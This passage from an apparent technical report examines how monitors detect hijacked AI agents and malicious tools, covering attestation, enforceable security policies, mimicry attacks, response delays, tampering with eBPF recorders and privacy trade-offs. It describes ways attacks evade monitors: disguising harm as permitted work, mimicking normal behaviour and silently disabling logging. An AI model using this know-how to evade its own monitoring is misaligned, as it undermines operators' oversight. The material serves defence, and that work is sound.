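Wagner and Soto described this kind of harm in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), where they imagined a compromised mail program that changed "is" to "isn't" in some of a chief executive's messages. They thought a system-call monitor could do little about it, but that an attacker could do only limited harm to the rest of the system without making system calls. That limit is less reassuring for agents, whose tools often have permission to send mail or change important records as part of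 their normal work.

### Tools on someone else's server

If the attacker had hosted the mail tool instead of publishing it, reading message content on the developer's computer would not have revealed the BCC. The computer would have sent the declared recipient, subject and body, and the remote server would have added the BCC afterwards. A local monitor can record only the request to a hosted tool and the reply.

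The simplest remedy is to run the tool locally, where a monitor can watch it. If that is impossible, the operator can check the records of the service the tool uses, such as the delivery log of the company's own Postmark account. But those records would not show whether the hosted tool had kept a copy of the message.

Remote attestation offers some evidence about the server itself. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, set out how a client could use it:

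1. The server runs the tool in a *trusted execution environment*, which uses hardware to protect the tool's memory even from the host's operating system.
2. The hardware signs a report on the environment. The report also contains a fingerprint of the server's encryption key and something that proves the report is fresh, such as a random number the client has just sent.
3. The client verifies the signature and the freshness, and confirms that the key in the report matches the key on its own connection.
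4. Further evidence identifies the software that is running, for comparison with an approved list.

Without the key comparison, an attacker could show the client a genuine report from an honest machine while a different machine handled the traffic.

Attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is harmless. A server running the malicious version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` could still pass attestation for that version. The client therefore also needs a list of reviewed versions.

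Many companies also put a load balancer or gateway in front of their servers to decrypt traffic and encrypt it again. The client then receives the gateway's key rather than the server's, so the comparison fails. Spina and colleagues say this problem affects most real deployments. One workaround is a second encrypted channel inside the first, but there is no standard for it yet. The tool's operator also has to agree to all of this, and a customer of a small hosted tool may have little power to insist.

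### Harmful actions that look like permitted work

Bao and colleagues point out that whether writing to the system's job schedule is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it. Similarly, AgentSpy missed all four runs of the backdoor attack it was tested on because the script changed a settings file that the agent was allowed to edit.

Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, argue that agents are unusually hard to monitor because a coding agent can do almost anything its user can, and its behaviour changes with each prompt. An operator can learn a conventional program's normal behaviour because its code limits what it can do. Hernández and Lo Prete work for Sysdig, which sells monitoring software, but the wide variation between honest runs in AgentSpy's tests supports their point.

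Their own detection rules flag a few actions that are suspicious whatever the agent's task, such as an unrelated program opening the folder where an agent keeps its access tokens. These rules work without determining why an action was taken, but they cover only those few actions.

Linking each action to its declared call helps reveal hijacking, but less so when the malicious action resembles the requested work. A new scheduled job is suspicious if the model declared only `pytest`. An extra job from a malicious hook would be much harder to notice if the user had asked the agent to reorganise the scheduled jobs, because a reviewer would have to compare the jobs one by one with those the model requested. When a call is vague or runs a large script, there may be no list of requested jobs to compare with.

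### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program just before a violation. The monitor's decisions can depend only on the steps so far, not on what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

Let σ be a run, written as a sequence of steps, and let ok(σ) mean that the run complies with the policy. Schneider shows that the policy must meet three conditions:

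1. It judges each run separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Later steps cannot repair a violation. If ok(τ) is false for a partial run τ, then ok(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
3. Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps. If ok(σ) is false, then ok is already false for the first *i* steps of σ, for some *i*.

Policies that meet all three are *safety properties*, which require that a particular bad thing never happens. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". In the second state, it stops the program at any attempt to send.

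The rule suggested earlier for ActPlane, which blocks outside connections once a program has read a private key, is of this kind. Schneider warns that such a rule works only if it covers every way of sending a message, some of which may be obscure.

A policy that an outsider must learn nothing about the key fails the first condition, because a monitor cannot check it from one run. To decide whether the data that `curl` sent depended on the key, the monitor would have to compare that data with what `curl` would have sent with a different key. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the one for ActPlane, but this rule also blocks some legitimate connections.

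Schneider's result does not rule out detecting execution-layer hijacking with a monitor. For example, a monitor could check the rule that the harness may start a program only for a declared call or an approved hook. Whether a run breaks this rule depends only on that run, and a violation is apparent as soon as the program starts and cannot be undone by later events. The rule is therefore a safety property, provided the monitor receives a trustworthy record of both the calls and the programs.

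The result also covers only enforcement during a run. An operator who can repeat a task in an isolated environment could change a decoy key between runs and check whether the outgoing data changes. The result doesn't cover analysis of a tool's code before it runs either, because such analysis considers runs that have not happened.

A monitor also cannot enforce every safety property, because it must be able to stop the action that would violate the property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. On the developer's computer, the kernel can refuse to start a program or open a connection. Once a remote service has accepted a request, a local monitor cannot prevent what the service does and usually cannot observe it.

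### Attacks designed to look normal

Wagner and Soto studied an attacker who knows how the monitor works and tries to stay within the behaviour it accepts. They targeted pH, a detector that learned the short sequences of system calls a program normally made and reacted to unfamiliar ones.

They trained pH on an FTP server, a program for transferring files, by running hundreds of large downloads over two days, and confirmed that pH detected a published attack on the server. They then searched by computer for a version of the attack that contained only familiar sequences. The original attack had no such version, but after they modified it by hand, the search found one that could still do serious harm. A related, stricter detector trained on the same data accepted every sequence in it.

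Wagner and Soto did not run the modified attack against a live server. They also tested only one attack, one program and one detector, so the experiment shows that the risk exists but not how common or practical such attacks would be.

The similar detector that Chen and colleagues tested on agents flagged nearly every clean run because agents' work is so varied. An operator would have to make this kind of detector accept far more sequences before using it, and an attacker could then use any of the added sequences too.

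The result applies less directly to monitors that record the details of each call. pH ignored the arguments, so opening an ordinary library looked the same as opening a password file. AgentSpy's rule on private keys depends on the file's path, so rearranging the other system calls would not hide the access. Wagner and Soto recommend recording arguments and errors, and keeping the set of accepted behaviour as small and precise as possible. Those measures would not have exposed `postmark-mcp`, which probably contacted the usual host and opened no unusual files.

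They also recommend that anyone proposing a detector analyse how well it resists evasion. Tether is the only agent monitor discussed earlier whose published tests included an agent instructed to evade it. Recall measured on attacks that weren't disguised as normal behaviour may greatly overstate how well a monitor would detect an attacker who has studied it.

### Harm done before anyone responds

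In a session that Hernández and Lo Prete recorded, a coding agent completed five rounds of tool use in 10 seconds and started programs 64 times, but the developer saw only one response. At that pace, the agent would complete about 150 more rounds if a person took five minutes to read an alert.

Blocking the system call removes the delay, but only for actions the operator can safely prohibit in advance. For other actions, Spina and colleagues suggest limiting what a compromised system can do next. A separate service gives a program the keys it needs for its data only while the system passes its checks, and revokes them if a check fails.

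The recommended interval between checks is 60 seconds. If a hijack can begin at any moment, it will run for an average of 30 seconds before the next check, long enough for about 15 rounds of tool use. An operator can shorten the interval or request an immediate check, but needs a reason to request one. Revoking a key also doesn't recover data the attacker has already copied.

Delaying irreversible actions would allow more time to respond to an alert. A company could hold its agents' outgoing mail for ten minutes and cancel any message that raised an alert. This suits mail and payments better than web requests, which usually need an immediate answer. The delay also has to come after the tool, in a system the attacker does not control. It would have stopped `postmark-mcp` only if something had checked the recipients during the delay.

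Some harm comes long after the hijack, for example when a planted job runs overnight. The operator can stop the job if the monitor recorded its creation and someone investigates before it runs.

### Tampering with the monitor

Schneider's analysis assumes that the monitored program cannot alter the monitor, and that the monitor's input is correct and complete. Whether this holds depends on the attacker's privileges:

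| What the attacker controls | Records the attacker could alter | Where to keep a safer record |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's account | Harness telemetry, shell wrappers and the developer's own log files | In a kernel recorder that runs under an administrator account |
| An administrator account | The recorder, its rules and its local log | Outside the virtual machine or on another computer |
| The kernel | The events that eBPF reports | Outside the virtual machine or on another computer |
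| The host of a virtual machine | The machine's disk and network traffic, and any memory that hardware does not protect | On another computer, with hardware-protected memory for the recorder |

A malicious hook normally has only the developer's privileges, so it cannot alter a recorder running in the kernel. But if the developer's account can gain administrator rights without a password, the hook can gain them too and lift that restriction. Immediately sending each event to another computer protects the events already sent, but an attacker who takes over the recorder can still falsify later ones.

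A virtual machine adds a stronger boundary because the agent runs on its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel does not automatically control the host. However, monitoring from the host gives less detail. It can record the virtual machine's network connections, but it cannot easily identify which program opened which file.

Operators can keep a detailed record inside the machine and a network record outside it, then compare them. A connection that appears only in the outside record suggests that someone has tampered with the inside one. The comparison would miss an attacker who hid only file accesses, or who sent the stolen data over a connection that appears in both records.

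#### MITRE's framework and trust in eBPF

Spina and colleagues address a more general version of this problem in a draft framework that covers programs in trusted execution environments, including AI systems, rather than only agents that use tools. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, released the draft for public comment in July with the University of Kansas and the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary. The framework is a specification, so it sets requirements and provides no detection rates.

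The framework divides the evidence about a system into three layers: the hardware and firmware, the software that was loaded, and the system's behaviour while it runs. eBPF supplies some of the evidence on behaviour, such as which programs started and which connections they made. A separate check compares important kernel tables, such as the one that directs system calls, with known good versions, and compares the loaded kernel modules with an approved list.

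If the kernel check fails, the whole system fails, even if the eBPF record looks normal. An operator can apply the same principle without adopting the framework by not treating a clean record from a kernel that may be compromised as evidence of a clean run.

The kernel check can miss an attacker with enough privilege to redirect kernel functions without changing any of those tables or modules. Spina and colleagues say that a thorough implementation should also list the active kernel hooks and compare them with the expected ones. Implementations that skip this step must disclose the omission.

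The framework also automatically fails a system that sends no evidence for twice the reporting interval (two minutes by default). Signatures and increasing sequence numbers stop an attacker from resending old results. These checks would not reveal a recorder that kept reporting on time but left out the attacker's events.

In *MITRE's New Framework*, Fuhriman (2026) argues that attackers already exploit this weakness. An attacker with administrator rights might alter or disable an eBPF program after the kernel has checked and loaded it. Fuhriman reports security tests in which malicious activity went unnoticed because someone had silently disabled the eBPF program that logged system calls, but does not say how many systems the testers examined or how often this happened. Fuhriman works for Invary, which helped write the framework and sells software that verifies running kernels.

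Operators can test the recorder by starting a harmless program at random times and checking that it appears in the record. This would expose a recorder that had stopped working, but not one that dropped only selected events.

### The cost to privacy

A record detailed enough to expose a hijack also reveals a lot about the people using the agent. Command arguments can contain passwords, and file names can reveal a client or a medical condition. Model traffic is even more sensitive because it includes the user's prompts and the contents of files the agent has read.

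AgentLoupe stores the model traffic it reads in a database and sends the record of each exchange, along with any linked exchanges, to a language model for analysis. If another company hosts that model, the monitor itself sends private material to that company. The database is also an attractive target for attackers because it may hold the secrets the monitor is supposed to protect.

Spina and colleagues reduce this exposure by analysing the raw evidence inside the protected environment and sending out only a signed verdict. But an investigator cannot learn from a "fail" verdict which file a program opened or where the data went. If the operator deletes the raw evidence too soon, nobody can answer those questions, and if it stays on the compromised system, the attacker may be able to destroy it.

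Attestation can also expose private information. Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026), in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, warn that a malicious verifier could use it to extract details that identify a device. Spina and colleagues also propose publishing verdicts in a public log, so that nobody can hide a failure. Depending on how the log identifies systems, outsiders might learn when a particular company's system failed.

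Operators can often collect less data without losing the evidence they need. The recipients alone would have revealed the `postmark-mcp` theft, so a monitor could have compared them and discarded the subject and body. For the `pytest` theft, the path of the private key and the outside host would be enough, without the contents of the file or the upload. However, an operator who keeps only selected fields has to guess in advance which ones an attacker will change. For example, a record of recipients would not show that a tool had altered the text of a message.
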